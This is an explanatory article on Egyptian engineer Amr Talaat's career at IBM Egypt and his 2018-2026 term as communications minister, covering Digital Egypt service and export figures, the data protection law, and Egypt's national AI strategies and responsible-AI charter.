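# Amr Talaat: from IBM Egypt to Minister of Communications and Information Technology

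## Career record: Cairo University, IBM and the cabinet

Amr Talaat is an Egyptian engineer who spent almost 30 years at IBM before he went into government. He joined IBM Egypt in August 1988 and became its country general manager, the head of IBM's business in Egypt, on 23 May 2010. He was Egypt's Minister of Communications and Information Technology from 14 June 2018 to 11 February 2026. The ministry (MCIT), which dates from 1999, draws up and carries out the state's plans for telecommunications and information technology, partly through bodies such as the Information Technology Industry Development Agency (ITIDA), which promotes the industry and its exports. Talaat now chairs the trustees of Egypt University of Informatics, which the ministry founded while he was minister.

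### Education and teaching

Talaat graduated from Cairo University's Faculty of Engineering in 1983, according to the Wilson Center's *Amr Talaat*, a speaker's biography from the Washington research institute. He studied communications engineering, according to Egypt University of Informatics' *Board of Trustees*. He also did some postgraduate work in electrical engineering at Cairo, and earned a master's in computer science from the Illinois Institute of Technology and an MBA from ESLSCA, a business school in Paris. None of the biographies dates the two master's degrees, but he listed both in a 2011 interview, Egypt Oil & Gas' *IBM celebrates A decade of technological excellence and innovation*.

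Sources disagree about which school awarded Talaat's doctorate. The Wilson Center and The Egyptian Gazette's *Biography of Communications and IT Minister Amr Talaat* both list a Doctor of Business Administration from the "University of Paris, Paris School of Business". Their wording is almost identical, so they probably draw on a single official text, and their agreement counts for little. Egypt University of Informatics lists a doctorate in business administration, with strategic management as the field, from ESLSCA, which the other two name only for his MBA. This version is newer, and its writer could have asked Talaat, but could also have merged the MBA and the doctorate while shortening a list of degrees. No source gives a year for the doctorate, but it probably came after the 2011 interview, in which Talaat's own list of degrees stopped at the MBA.

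He also taught part-time at Cairo University. The Wilson Center calls him an adjunct professor and lists his subjects as marketing and sales strategy, organizational behaviour and strategic management. Egypt University of Informatics describes him as an assistant professor in the engineering faculty, ordinarily a permanent post. The adjunct title fits better with a full-time job at IBM, and the subjects listed are business-school subjects.

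The Wilson Center also lists him as a member of the technology board of the state's Academy of Scientific Research and Technology and as chairman of the technology committee of the American Chamber of Commerce in Egypt. The chamber post presumably dates from his IBM years, since a serving minister would be an odd choice to run a business association's committee.

### From sales representative to country general manager

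Talaat told Egypt Oil & Gas that he began at IBM as a sales representative. He later managed the Business Partner Organization, which works with the outside firms that resell IBM's products, and the Systems and Technology Group, IBM's hardware business. He became Territory Manager in 2005, and five years later he held IBM's top job in Egypt. Although he had studied engineering, he rose through commercial posts.

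Talaat gave his full title as Territory Manager, IBM Egypt, and no biography puts him in charge of IBM's business in any other country. IBM Egypt did serve clients on several continents, through service centres it ran from Cairo.

### The Cairo service centres

In a service centre of this kind, IBM employees in Cairo answer calls, maintain systems or write software for IBM customers in other countries. The customers pay abroad and the staff earn Egyptian salaries, so the centre is in effect an exporter.

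IBM Egypt had three such centres in 2011, by Talaat's account to Egypt Oil & Gas, with clients in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Four years later he counted six. He told fDi Intelligence, a publication on foreign investment, that the expansion had begun in 2005 and had gone two ways, with more people in each centre and more centres. Three of the six had come since 2011, through what he called "the turmoil and the uprisings". The six divided the work as follows:

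- one handled call-centre work and outsourcing
- two provided maintenance services for clients in North America
- one carried out IBM projects from Europe to Latin America
- one sold IBM products by digital means
- one developed software, including embedded systems, voice recognition and Arabic versions of IBM products

The arithmetic is consistent with Talaat's March 2015 interview with Al-Aees, *IBM awaits summit to complete vision on projects to invest in*, in which he named the three new centres: a Global Competency Center for Hardware, another for software, and the Middle East and Africa Digital Sales Center. At the start of 2018 he still spoke of six centres, so any growth after 2015 came from hiring rather than new openings.

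The Digital Sales Center, the best documented of them, opened in February 2015 at a cost of 3 million dollars, according to a press release that Zawya (2015) carried. Its staff sold to IBM's clients and business partners across 70 countries by video call, screen sharing and text chat, in Arabic, English, French and Portuguese. IBM opened the centre under a deal with the Egyptian government that was to bring over 800 new jobs within three years. The investment was small for a company that then had some 400,000 employees worldwide, and Egypt stood to gain mostly from the salaries.

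The 800 jobs were a promise and may not have materialized. The release announcing them came from a public-relations firm working for the Egypt Economic Development Conference, an investors' meeting that the government was about to hold in Sharm el-Sheikh. Talaat told fDi Intelligence in 2015 that IBM had thousands of jobs in Egypt and that Egyptians held 99% of them. When an interviewer asked two years later whether the cheaper currency had added jobs, he said that of course it had, but that he had no specific number.

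### What he argued as an IBM manager

Talaat gave interviews throughout his eight years as head of IBM Egypt, and several ideas from them recur in the work of the ministry he later led.

His most constant theme was labour. In 2011, a few months after the uprising that ended Hosni Mubarak's presidency, he told Egypt Oil & Gas that the country's value to IBM lay in its pool of young talent, the same young people who had led the revolution. In 2015 he told fDi Intelligence more bluntly that Egypt had very promising technical skills and that it was "easy to hire people at relatively low cost". In the same interview he said that education and training most needed improving. The two claims are compatible because six centres need a few thousand good graduates, and a country of 90 million can supply them even if most of its graduates lack the skills.

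IBM did some of the training itself. It gave universities free curricula and software, took on interns, and worked with the ministry's institute for new graduates. By 2017, according to Talaat, IBM had trained more than 5,000 students under an agreement with the Supreme Council of Universities.

His second argument concerned the currency. In November 2016 Egypt stopped defending the pound's exchange rate, and the pound lost roughly half its value against the dollar within weeks. Talaat welcomed this in an interview with Alaa El-Din, in *Cloud computing, artificial intelligence, data analytics key solutions for growth*. The interview must date from mid-2017, since he referred to the decisions of "last November" and to a course due to begin in September. He argued that IBM's national units compete for the company's international work, and that the Cairo unit's costs are largely in pounds. When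 the pound falls, the same project costs less in dollars, so Cairo can win work that would otherwise go to India, the Philippines, Poland, Vietnam or Romania.

This is a sound account of an exporter's position, but it works less well as a judgment of the flotation as a whole, because a weaker pound also makes imported equipment more expensive for Egyptian buyers and reduces what households can afford. When the interviewer raised the loss of purchasing power, Talaat answered that customers in that position change their priorities rather than stop spending, and that IBM would offer them suitable products.

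Talaat told Alaa El-Din that the state could improve its services by linking government agencies through a single digital identity for each citizen. This is the idea most relevant to his later office. Agencies that keep separate files cannot reliably tell when two records belong to the same person, and a common identity solves that. He suggested that the government use the linked records to work out how many citizens were eligible for state support for the poor and plan accordingly. He also thought technology could reduce corruption by separating officials from the citizens they serve, presumably because citizens would no longer deal in person with someone they could bribe.

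He discussed data again around the start of 2018, in Daily News Egypt's *IBM shift towards digital economy creates new business opportunities*. He said that if more people drew their salaries through bank cards, decision makers could analyse how money moved through the economy. Egypt still lacked "more accurate, integrated, and diverse data", he said. He spoke to Alaa El-Din about keeping data secure from attack. He did not discuss in either interview what limits there should be on the state's own use of linked records.

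In all of this, Talaat was also openly selling IBM's products to the government he would later join. He told fDi Intelligence in 2015 that information technology offered solutions in security, education, health, energy consumption and tax fraud, and that IBM had world-class products in every one of these fields. By 2017, IBM was working with the communications ministry to automate and modernize government authorities, chiefly with data analysis software. It was in contact with the education ministry and with the authorities building the New Administrative Capital, the planned city east of Cairo that was to house the government. It was also negotiating with several agencies over software to detect unusual movements in security camera footage, which Talaat argued was useful because a person watching the screens loses concentration after 22 minutes.

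IBM also worked with ITIDA, the agency Talaat would later oversee as minister. In 2014 they began a project to teach cloud computing to 100 Egyptian software companies. A later agreement gave small firms a place on IBM's cloud platform, with technology that Talaat valued at 120,000 dollars a year for each company. When Daily News Egypt asked him whether artificial intelligence threatened humanity, he repeated IBM's position that it would amplify human ability rather than replace it.

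Talaat had data software to sell when he argued for a digital identity. That doesn't weaken his argument, but it does make his interviews weak evidence that the state needed what IBM was offering. They are better evidence of what he knew, when he took office, about which agencies were buying and how they bought. He told Daily News Egypt that the main challenge for suppliers was to provide integrated systems rather than simply deliver hardware, which is also a fair description of the job he took on a few months later.

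### Minister, 2018 to 2026

Talaat took office on 14 June 2018 in Prime Minister Mostafa Madbouly's first cabinet, replacing Yasser ElKady. He was one of 12 new ministers, but Enterprise, a Cairo business newsletter, called the cabinet one of continuity. The newsletter reported that his priorities were improving telephone and internet service, supporting entrepreneurship and developing skills. It gave his rise at IBM as background but did not discuss IBM as a supplier to the state.

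He then kept his post through three rounds of cabinet changes. In December 2019, six new members joined the cabinet and four ministers took on new or larger portfolios, but Enterprise's *Meet your new cabinet* listed communications among the ministries with "no change at the top". The evidence for August 2022 is indirect but good enough. Amwal Al Ghad's *Who leads economic portfolios in Egypt's new Cabinet?*, from July 2024, says that the outgoing tourism minister and the minister for state-owned companies both took office in August 2022, while Talaat had held his post since June 2018.

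The cabinet change of July 2024 was more extensive. Madbouly's government had resigned a month before the new one took the oath on 3 July. ABC News' *Egypt swears in a new Cabinet* described the changes in the defence and economic portfolios as major. New ministers took over finance, investment, petroleum, electricity, supply and housing. Talaat took the oath again and served another 19 months.

Talaat held the post for almost seven years and eight months, longer than anyone else since the ministry's foundation. Tarek Kamel, the next longest-serving minister, held it from July 2004 to February 2011. The ministry had six heads in the little over seven years between Kamel and Talaat, so Talaat had far more time to carry out his policies than his immediate predecessors had.

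His term ended on 11 February 2026. Parliament had approved a reshuffle the day before, and President Abdel Fattah El-Sisi swore in 23 people, some of them ministers already in office. Raafat Hindi replaced Talaat as minister, Ahram Online reported in *El-Sisi swears in 23 cabinet members in wide-ranging Egyptian gov't reshuffle* (2026).

The government gave no public reason for replacing Talaat. The official statement, the Egyptian Presidency's *President El-Sisi Witnesses Swearing-in of the New Ministers* (2026), lists the appointments and reports the president's general remarks on evaluating performance and bringing new talent into state institutions, but does not mention him. Business Today Egypt's *Egyptian parliament approves cabinet reshuffle* (2026) gives the reshuffle's aims as economic growth, infrastructure and social programmes. The Associated Press' *Egypt appoints a new defense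 minister and swears in its reshuffled Cabinet* (2026) describes the background as an ailing economy and regional conflicts. None of these reports explains why particular ministers were replaced. The ministers of planning, investment, housing and higher education lost their posts on the same day.

The choice of successor is evidence against a break over policy. Hindi, an engineer, had been Talaat's deputy minister for infrastructure. He had held senior posts in the ministry since mid-2018 and, according to Egyptian Streets, had also been acting head of the National Telecom Regulatory Authority (NTRA) since March 2024. NTRA's *Engineer Raafat Hendy Minister of Communications and Information Technology* (2026) lists the priorities he set out the day after he took the oath, which Talaat could also have endorsed: more and better digital services, stronger infrastructure, and the adoption of new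 technologies including artificial intelligence.

### Chairman of Egypt University of Informatics

On 2 November 2026 the Egyptian press reported that Talaat was chairman of the trustees of Egypt University of Informatics. Al Shorouk's *الدكتور عمرو طلعت رئيسا لمجلس أمناء جامعة مصر للمعلوماتية* (2026) was among the first reports. The accounts differ on who chose him. According to Vetogate's *بالأسماء، إعادة تشكيل مجلس أمناء جامعة مصر للمعلوماتية واختيار عمرو طلعت رئيسا* (2026), Hindi issued a decree that re-formed the board with Talaat as chairman. السيد (2026) reported instead, in the daily Youm7's *بعد اختياره رئيسا لأمناء مصر للمعلوماتية.. عمرو طلعت*, that the trustees chose him at a procedural session chaired by the higher education minister and attended by Hindi. Both may be true if the trustees endorsed the decree's choice at that session.

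The date of the appointment is harder to establish because none of these reports dates the decree. The website of Egypt University of Informatics already listed Talaat as chairman on 31 August 2026. The university's acting president told Vetogate that the decree renewed confidence in all the board's members, which also suggests that the board was already sitting. But in November Talaat spoke of his pride at joining it. Most likely, he became chairman between leaving office in February and the end of August, and the November decree and session made the appointment formal.

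As minister, Talaat had issued the decree that formed an earlier version of this board, with former Egyptian president Adly Mansour as chairman and Hindi as a member, as Egypt University of Informatics announced at the time.

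## Digital Egypt in the government's own figures

Digital Egypt is the programme through which Talaat's ministry put government services online, trained people for digital work and promoted technology exports. The government adopted it in 2018 as its information and communications technology strategy up to 2030. Almost all the figures on its results come from the ministry or the cabinet, and they don't always agree, often because officials counted different things.

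### Three pillars and two foundations

OECD's *Streamlining public service delivery in Egypt* describes the programme as having three pillars (digital transformation, digital skills and jobs, and digital innovation) and two foundations, infrastructure and legislation. Talaat explained the pillars in Business Today Egypt's *Minister states that with digital transformation, MCIT seeks to adapt information tech* (2021). Digital transformation meant digitising government services, together with the ministries that provide them. The skills pillar covered training for students, graduates, professionals, women and people with disabilities. The innovation pillar was to encourage research and start-ups.

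Talaat said in Business Monthly's *ICT Sector Is Outgrowing Egypt’s GDP* that "the programs and initiatives change, but the pillars remain the same," though the pillars did shift a little. In December 2025 he listed four for the American Chamber of Commerce in Egypt, according to Daily News Egypt's *Egypt’s digital exports reach $7.4bn over seven years*: innovation, services for citizens, growth and exports, and jobs. Exports, which he had argued for at IBM, had become an aim in their own right.

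The communications ministry does not own most of the services it puts online. Most ministries now have a digital transformation unit that reports to their own leadership, and the OECD notes that the communications ministry can advise these units but not bind them. The OECD also found that ministries did not consistently simplify procedures before digitalising them, so citizens may face the same unnecessary steps online as they did in person.

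Results are hardest to judge for the innovation pillar. Its main product is the Creativa Innovation Hubs, a chain of centres for entrepreneurs. President El-Sisi opened eight in 2022, and there were 20 by the end of 2023, according to The Egyptian Gazette. Officials also cite foreign investment in technology start-ups, which Business Today Egypt (2022) put at 190 million dollars in 2020 and 490 million in 2021. That rise came before the eight hubs opened, so they cannot have caused it.

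### How a service works

Drivers who needed a record of traffic violations for some official purpose used to get a paper certificate from one agency and take it to another. Talaat said in December 2025 that direct links between the agencies' systems had made the paper unnecessary, according to Business Monthly's *Egypt’s Communications Minister Maps the Digital Future, Key Takeaways* (2026). Presumably the office that needs the record now looks it up itself.

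Most services on the Digital Egypt platform, the website and app for citizens, follow a common pattern. Mahmoud Badawi, the assistant minister for digital transformation, described it at a conference in October 2026, as السيد reported in Youm7. The designers identified nine procedures that government services share and built the platform around them. From the citizen's side, a service runs roughly as follows:

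1. The citizen looks it up in an online guide, which lists the steps, conditions and documents.
2. The citizen fills in an electronic form and submits it.
3. The citizen pays the fee.
4. The agency issues the document and the citizen receives it.

Sharing procedures also saves developers work, because they can build a payment or identity component once and use it in many services. A presentation published by the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA) shows this approach, with common components for digital identity, payment, document exchange and connections to national databases.

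Exchanging data between agencies takes longer than the citizen's four steps suggest, because errors in the databases have to be corrected first or the link will spread them. In a project to link the traffic and social insurance systems, officials had to clean the databases and verify the registration data for vehicles, institutions and driving licences before they could begin automatic exchange through the government's digital gateway, according to Amwal Al Ghad's *Egypt’s PM reviews progress on digital linkage of social insurance, traffic systems*.

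SAMENA Council, a telecommunications industry association, carried a report from the 2022/23 fiscal year that the government had linked all its databases. This official claim is hard to accept, because in 2026 the communications and supply ministries were still discussing how to share databases for the food subsidy card, according to ITWeb Africa's *Egypt accelerates govt digitisation push*. The claim may have meant that a common connection existed, not that every agency was using it.

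The ministry's larger plan was for shared national databases. According to the OECD, one of these, Citizen 360, was to hold all of a citizen's data, including state support, skills, property and residence. It resembles the linked records Talaat had proposed at IBM.

Some services still require a visit. Badawi said in El Watan's *مفاجأة سارة للمواطنين* (2026) that officials may need to see a signature, check a person's identity or confirm that the person understands the transaction. He expected the ministry's digital identity app to make some notary and commercial registry services fully remote.

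### Users and transactions

Talaat told Business Monthly that the platform opened in June 2020 with 34 services. It had 168 by October 2023, according to *Egypt's digital transformation revolutionizes access to government services* (Zain, 2023), and 210 by December 2025.

The cabinet usually measures user growth from July 2022, when the platform was formally inaugurated. It counted 1 million registered users then and more than 8 million in June 2025, according to Ahram Online's *8 mln citzens benefit from Digital Egypt platform* (2025). Arab Finance's *Digital Egypt platform expands services, user base in 2025* (2025) puts the number at 10.4 million by December 2025, which is about one Egyptian in ten.

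The June figure is odd because the ministry had already announced more than 9 million users in March, as Egypt Today's *Egypt Digital Platform provides 182 e-services, has 9m registered users* (2025) reported. The cabinet's June statement probably reused an old number, since its count for 2024 was 8.1 million and a million people are unlikely to have closed their accounts in the spring.

The figures for 2022 are much further apart. The ministry's own report for that year, cited by the OECD, gives 6.5 million subscribers and 28.3 million transactions. The cabinet's figures are 1 million users in July 2022 and only 7.8 million transactions in 2024. The two sets of figures cannot measure the same thing. The ministry was offering services through five channels at the time (the platform, mobile apps, call centres, post offices and citizen service centres), and its totals may have covered them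 all. If so, some of the platform's later growth came from people who already used another channel.

The cabinet reported 23.8 million transactions in 2025 as of early December, which is about 2.3 for each of the 10.4 million users. That is not obviously low, since few people need official documents every month. But it is an average, and some accounts may have been idle all year.

Arab Finance describes the 23.8 million transactions as a 300% rise, which would put the 2024 total just under 6 million. The cabinet later gave the 2024 figure as 7.8 million, which means transactions roughly tripled. "A 300% rise" is probably a mistake for "300% of last year's total".

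Vetogate's *تجاوزت 25 مليون معاملة واستعلام، منصة "مصر الرقمية" تحقق طفرة في الخدمات* (2026) gives the cabinet's full-year figures of 10.7 million users and more than 25 million "transactions and inquiries". Because the total includes inquiries, a student who looks up an exam seat number, a service added in 2025, apparently adds as much to it as someone who obtains a court document. Without a breakdown, readers cannot tell from the total how many trips to government offices the platform has saved.

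Use has continued to grow since Talaat left. The platform had over 12 million users at the end of June 2026, according to El Watan's *«الاتصالات»: 12 مليون مستخدم على منصة مصر الرقمية بنهاية يونيو الماضي* (2026), and Badawi reported more than 20 million transactions in the first half of the year. That is about 1.7 transactions per user in six months, well above the 2025 rate.

### Exports

Talaat's best-known figure is 7.4 billion dollars of annual digital exports, the government's measure of technology and technology-based services sold abroad. Daily News Egypt, reporting a speech, gave it as a total "over the past seven years". But Invest in Egypt, a government publication, gives exports of 4.5 billion dollars for the 2020/21 fiscal year and 4.9 billion for 2021/22, which together exceed 7.4 billion. Reporting the same speech, Abdelhamid (2025), in *Egypt’s digital exports leap by 124%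 to $7.4 bln in 7 years*, compared 7.4 billion in 2025 with 3.3 billion in 2018.

A 124% rise to 7.4 billion dollars is consistent with a starting figure of 3.3 billion. Spread evenly over seven years, the growth is about 12% a year, enough to double exports every six years. Business Today Egypt reported a higher starting figure, 3.6 billion dollars for the 2018/19 fiscal year, which would make the rise about 106%.

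Outsourcing exports, which centres in Egypt earn by working for foreign clients, doubled from 2.4 billion dollars in 2022 to 4.8 billion in 2025. Total digital exports were 4.9 billion dollars in 2022, according to ITIDA's *Egypt digital exports hit 4.9bln dollar in 2022*. Subtracting outsourcing from total digital exports leaves 2.5 billion dollars in 2022 and 2.6 billion in 2025. By the government's figures, nearly all the growth over those three years came from outsourcing, the business Talaat had run at IBM.

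It is less clear how much of this the ministry caused. The pound lost about two thirds of its value against the dollar between early 2022 and March 2024. Talaat argued in 2017 that a cheaper pound helps Cairo win work, which would be true under any minister. ITIDA's agreements with foreign companies may have helped Egypt take advantage of the cheaper pound.

The government's targets for outsourcing are inconsistent. Abdelhamid reported that it was aiming for 9 billion dollars by 2026. *H.E. Dr. Rania Al-Mashat Presents 2025/2026 Development Targets for Egypt's Communications* (2025), from Egypt's Ministry of Planning, Economic Development, and International Cooperation, gives a target of 6 billion for the 2025/26 fiscal year, within total digital exports of 8.5 billion. Growing from 4.8 billion to 6 billion requires a 25% increase, which is about the recent yearly rate, while reaching 9 billion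 within a year requires 88%. The 9 billion figure would be plausible as a target for all digital exports, and it may have started as one.

Talaat also missed an early target for the sector's share of gross domestic product. In January 2021 he hoped to raise it from 4.4% to 8% within three years, but almost five years later he put it at about 6%. The 4.4% starting figure is doubtful, since in the 2025 speech he put the earlier share at 3.2%, and Invest in Egypt lists 2.8% for 2021/22.

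### Jobs

Companies promised jobs in two sets of agreements, and only the older set has had time to produce results. Under the older set, 29 companies agreed in 2022 to open or expand outsourcing centres, with a target of 34,000 jobs. Talaat said in the speech reported by Daily News Egypt that these agreements had produced 60,000 jobs by the end of 2024.

A total of 60,000 would be 76% more than promised, but the two numbers may not cover the same companies. ITIDA and Invest in Egypt both count 48 companies with agreements in 2022. If the promise came from 29 of them and the result from all 48, the comparison overstates the programme's success. The 60,000 is also the minister's own count, with no list of employers to support it.

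The second set dates from November 2025, when 55 Egyptian and foreign companies signed agreements at an outsourcing summit to create 75,000 jobs over three years. NTRA's *Dr. Amr Talaat, Minister of Communications and Information Technology meets with members* (2025) also gives both numbers. These jobs are still a promise, and nobody can check the total before late 2028.

### Training and the university

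Talaat says the number of people trained in technology rose from 4,000 in the 2018/19 fiscal year to 500,000 in 2024/25. That is a 125-fold increase, though Daily News Egypt calls it 200-fold, a ratio that matches his goal of 800,000 for 2025/26. The national plan had a lower target for 2025/26, just over 600,000.

It is unclear who counts as a trainee. Talaat's speech covered classroom teaching, online courses and mixtures of the two, and he singled out MaharaTech, the ministry's website for online courses. The official totals come with no minimum number of hours or requirement to finish the course. A total could therefore include both someone who took a short course at home and someone who studied full-time for a year. Growth on this scale would be almost impossible in classrooms alone, so the figure probably reflects mainly the spread of online courses, and it is poor evidence of how many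 people became employable.

The more intensive training programmes reach fewer people. The Digital Egypt Builders Initiative offers engineering and computing graduates scholarships for advanced study, and the Digital Egypt Cubs Initiative teaches schoolchildren. Both are priorities in the 2025/26 plan. The ministry also helped to increase the number of technical secondary schools specialising in communications from one in 2021 to 27.

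Egypt University of Informatics, whose board of trustees Talaat now chairs, belongs to the same pillar. The ministry founded it in the New Administrative Capital to specialise in digital fields, and it took its first students in 2021. Talaat announced the graduation of its first cohort in his December 2025 speech. A few hundred such graduates may be more useful to an employer hiring software engineers than many thousands of people with online course certificates.

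### The data protection law

Egypt passed its Personal Data Protection Law, No. 151, in 2020, the year the platform opened. The law needed executive regulations, the detailed rules on how organisations must comply. Talaat issued them as Decision No. 816 of 2025, more than five years after the law's publication, according to *Egypt* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Baker McKenzie. The regulations also gave a new Personal Data Protection Center the power to supervise and enforce the law.

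Sources disagree on when the regulations took effect. Digital Policy Alert's *Egypt* gives 2 November 2025, the day after their publication in the Official Gazette. CADE's *Egypt implements data protection after* gives 10 November for both publication and entry into force. The earlier date is more likely, because organisations' compliance period ended on 1 November 2026, according to Masaar's *‘Wasl’ Newsletter* (2026), exactly a year after the earlier publication date.

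The platform therefore grew from 34 services to about 200, and to some 10 million users, before the rules for applying the law existed. Organisations need licences to handle personal data, but Masaar's *As the Compliance Deadline Nears* (2026) found that the law, the regulations and the Center's guidance differ on the time limit for deciding an application. A company that had applied on time could reach the compliance deadline without knowing whether its application was overdue, pending or refused.

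### Online-only services and people without access

In March 2025, the ministry said it would offer some services only on the Digital Egypt platform to encourage people to use it. In November, after Talaat presented the platform's progress to the prime minister, the cabinet announced that it was considering ending some in-person services, according to Ahram Online's *Cairo to move select public services online through Digital Egypt platform* (2025).

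The OECD warns in general terms that favouring online delivery of services can discriminate against people who lack internet access or digital skills. DG Trésor, the French Treasury, attributes the poor results of Egypt's earlier online services partly to the digital divide, weak technology in outlying regions and mistrust of new technology. The government's plan for 2025/26 set a target of only about 31% of internet users carrying out transactions with the government, which leaves out everyone who is not online.

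Cabinet spokesman Mohamed El-Homosany acknowledged that some citizens still preferred to obtain birth certificates and similar papers in person. He promised that the online services would be just as efficient and cost no more, and that citizens would have ample notice before any counter closed. These assurances are reasonable for people who prefer the counter, but they do little for those without a smartphone.

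The post offices are a better answer. The 2025/26 plan included turning 200 of them into integrated service centres, where staff can help with government business. Citizens can already request birth, death, marriage and divorce certificates at Egypt Post branches, which the UN's postal agency presents as a way to reach remote and underserved areas (UPU, 2026). If a clerk can submit the digital application, citizens can use an online-only service without going online themselves. Whether this works depends on which services the branches offer and how far people must travel.

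In 2025, 73 services were available only through the platform and other digital channels, according to cabinet figures reported by Vetogate. They include court, traffic prosecution, notary and commercial registry services, as well as housing services and those of the supply ministry, which is responsible for subsidised food. The objection is strongest for these last two, because poorer households depend on them and are less likely to be online.

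### His successor's priorities

Raafat Hindi had added digital transformation to his portfolio in 2024 as Talaat's deputy, according to ITIDA's *Raafat Hindy*.

NTRA reported that Hindi promised to raise digital exports, expand outsourcing centres and attract investment in electronics manufacturing, in addition to the general aims he set out the day after taking the oath. Mobile phones were the most likely product to build on, as output had risen from 3.3 million in 2024 to over 10 million in 2025. He also promised to keep connecting villages under Decent Life, the presidential programme for rural areas, so that their residents could use digital services.

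In his first months, he worked on the same projects. In the spring he met the planning minister and a deputy finance minister to prepare agreements with global technology companies, according to Egypt Today's *Egypt boosts digital push through new tech partnerships* (2026). He also reviewed the smart card for food subsidies with the supply minister. The ministry aims for the platform to handle more than 40 million transactions in 2026.

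## Artificial intelligence policy: documents and statements

About six months before Talaat became minister, Daily News Egypt asked him whether artificial intelligence (AI) was a threat to humanity. He described AI as making predictions from data that people generate, and said it had pros and cons. He expected people and machines to be "working side-by-side", with AI adding to human ability, which IBM called augmented intelligence. This answer suited IBM, which sold AI to employers. It left most of the question open, because a tool that adds to human ability also helps people who mean harm.

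The interview is undated but probably appeared in the last weeks of 2017 or the first days of 2018. Daily News Egypt lists its IBM articles from newest to oldest, and the interview comes just below a notice of a conference due in January 2018. Talaat is not known to have made any public statement as minister on catastrophic risk from AI or loss of human control over it.

### The National Council for Artificial Intelligence

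AI policy became a formal part of Talaat's job on 21 November 2019, when the cabinet approved a National Council for Artificial Intelligence. The communications minister chairs it, and the members include other ministers and the heads of public bodies, according to Egypt Today's *Cabinet approves establishing national artificial intelligence council* (2019). The council draws up the national AI strategy and oversees how the government carries it out.

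The council's legal basis is Decree No 2889, according to *TMT 2025*, a guide to technology law (Shehata, Kamel and colleagues, 2025). The council had made no binding rules on AI by 2025. Chambers and Partners' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025) reports that Egypt relied on ethical guidelines and on laws written for other purposes.

Under the council's guidelines, the communications ministry supervises the government's AI projects and reports on them to the council. As minister, Talaat therefore reported to a body he also chaired. This arrangement may have sped up decisions, but it provided weak oversight.

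In January 2026, a few weeks before Talaat left office, the cabinet added quantum computing and emerging technologies to the National Council for Artificial Intelligence's responsibilities and renamed the council to reflect the change, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cabinet expanded National Council for Artificial Intelligence mandate to include quantum computing*.

### The first strategy, 2021

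President El-Sisi launched the first National AI Strategy in 2021. It had four pillars: AI in government, AI for development, training, and external relations. In a foreword to the National Council for Artificial Intelligence's *Egypt National AI Strategy* (2021), Talaat supported working through the African Union and the Arab League towards a common vision. The strategy was a plan for the government's own work and imposed no legal duties on companies or the public.

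The best account of the first strategy's results is in its replacement, the National Council for Artificial Intelligence's *Egypt National Artificial Intelligence Strategy Second Edition (2025-2030)*. Those results include more university faculties of AI, the Applied Innovation Center, which builds AI tools for public purposes, and a high-performance computer with 68 GPUs, the processors developers use to train AI models. A computer of that size can train a specialised tool such as a speech recogniser, but it is far too small to train a large language model that could compete with the leading ones.

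### The charter, 2023

The council launched the Egyptian Charter for Responsible AI in April 2023, at a meeting that Talaat chaired, Arab Finance's *Egypt launches Charter for Responsible AI* (2023) reported. He said the council would review it every year. The National Council for AI's *Egyptian Charter for Responsible AI* (2023) contains 13 general guidelines for everyone involved with AI and 16 more technical ones, mainly for organisations that develop, deploy or manage it. Some of them ask a good deal:

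- People have a right to know when they are dealing with an AI system, for example in an automated call centre.
- Anyone whom a system adversely affects should be able to challenge the result, with a plain explanation of the factors and logic behind it.
- Developers should not design AI mainly to replace human labour, except in dangerous work.
- Humans make the final decisions and can modify, stop or retire a system. Its owner chooses who holds that power.
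- Foreign companies must train the models they bring to Egypt on local data, and respect local customs and religious traditions.

None of this has legal force of its own. The charter set no penalties, and the council described it as a "soft launch" meant to raise awareness of the ethical questions and show investors and ranking bodies that Egypt was ready for AI. A foreign company that ignored the guideline on local data would face penalties only if it had also broken an existing law, such as those on consumer protection, cybercrime or personal data. The data protection law still lacked its executive regulations.

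The guidelines for government projects have the best chance of being followed. Before starting a project, an agency should ask whether AI is the best way to solve the problem, whether suitable data exist, and whether the process it wants to improve already works. The council wrote that "AI is not a solution for broken processes", which is sound advice given the OECD's finding that ministries did not always simplify procedures before putting them online. As supervisor, the communications ministry could insist on an assessment, but it has no power to bind other ministries' digital units, so a determined ministry could probably go ahead without one.

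### The second strategy, 2025 to 2030

Talaat announced the second strategy in December 2024, and the council issued it on 22 January 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Council for Artificial Intelligence unveiled second edition of National AI Strategy*.

The strategy has six pillars: governance, technology, data, infrastructure, ecosystem (mainly start-ups and investment) and talent. Talaat also spoke of six, before and after its publication. Digital Watch's summary, *Egypt's national AI strategy*, is unreliable because it gives four pillars and presents the national AI council as a proposal more than five years after the cabinet approved it.

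The strategy sets the following targets, most of them for 2030:

- The communications and information technology sector contributes 7.7% of gross domestic product.
- 26% of the workforce, described as a "marginal population", benefits from AI tools.
- 36% of the public has access to AI products in daily life within five years.
- The number of AI professionals doubles to 30,000.
- More than 250 successful AI companies are set up with government support.
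- Egyptian researchers publish 6,000 AI papers a year, twice the current number.

The first three look more like forecasts than goals. The strategy's footnotes cite a PwC report on AI's economic impact in the Middle East, an International Monetary Fund article and an Ipsos opinion survey for them, and the text does not explain how the government would reach these percentages. The GDP figure is also lower than the 8% that Talaat had once hoped to reach by early 2024. The last three targets are easier to check, although counting the "successful" companies would require a definition of success.

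The strategy also includes plans for a national foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model that developers could adapt for particular industries. In the document, the council listed poor data, inadequate research infrastructure and the loss of researchers to employers abroad among Egypt's weaknesses and threats.

Like the first strategy, this one binds nobody outside government. It promised a regulatory system, and the council wrote, prematurely, that an AI law was "in its final development phase". In 2026 Egypt published guidelines for everyone who develops or uses AI in the country. The OECD lists them as non-binding, and they were meant to inform the drafting of a future law, according to Middle East AI News' *Egypt publishes AI governance framework & GenAI guidelines*. The strategy's executive plan, which has 56 indicators for tracking progress, was approved only under Talaat's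 successor, as Cairo Governorate's *Egypt advances AI strategy, digital governance* reported.

### The uses he cited

Talaat's favourite example of AI in use was a program that turns spoken Egyptian Arabic into text. Courts use it to produce the minutes of hearings. The second strategy gives its accuracy as 94.1%, which the council called the highest in the world for the Egyptian accent. Talaat put it above 96% in November 2025, in EnterpriseAM's *CIT Minister Amr Talaat on how AI is shaking up the economy* (2025). Three weeks later he put it at 95%, in a speech to the American Chamber of Commerce in Egypt that Business Monthly reported.

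The differences are small enough to come from rounding or from successive versions of the program. More importantly, none of the three accounts explains what the percentage measures. If it is the share of words transcribed correctly, 95% means one wrong word in every 20, or about six a minute at an ordinary speaking pace. That is accurate enough for a first draft, but someone would have to correct the text before it could serve as a court record, because a single missed "not" can reverse a witness's meaning.

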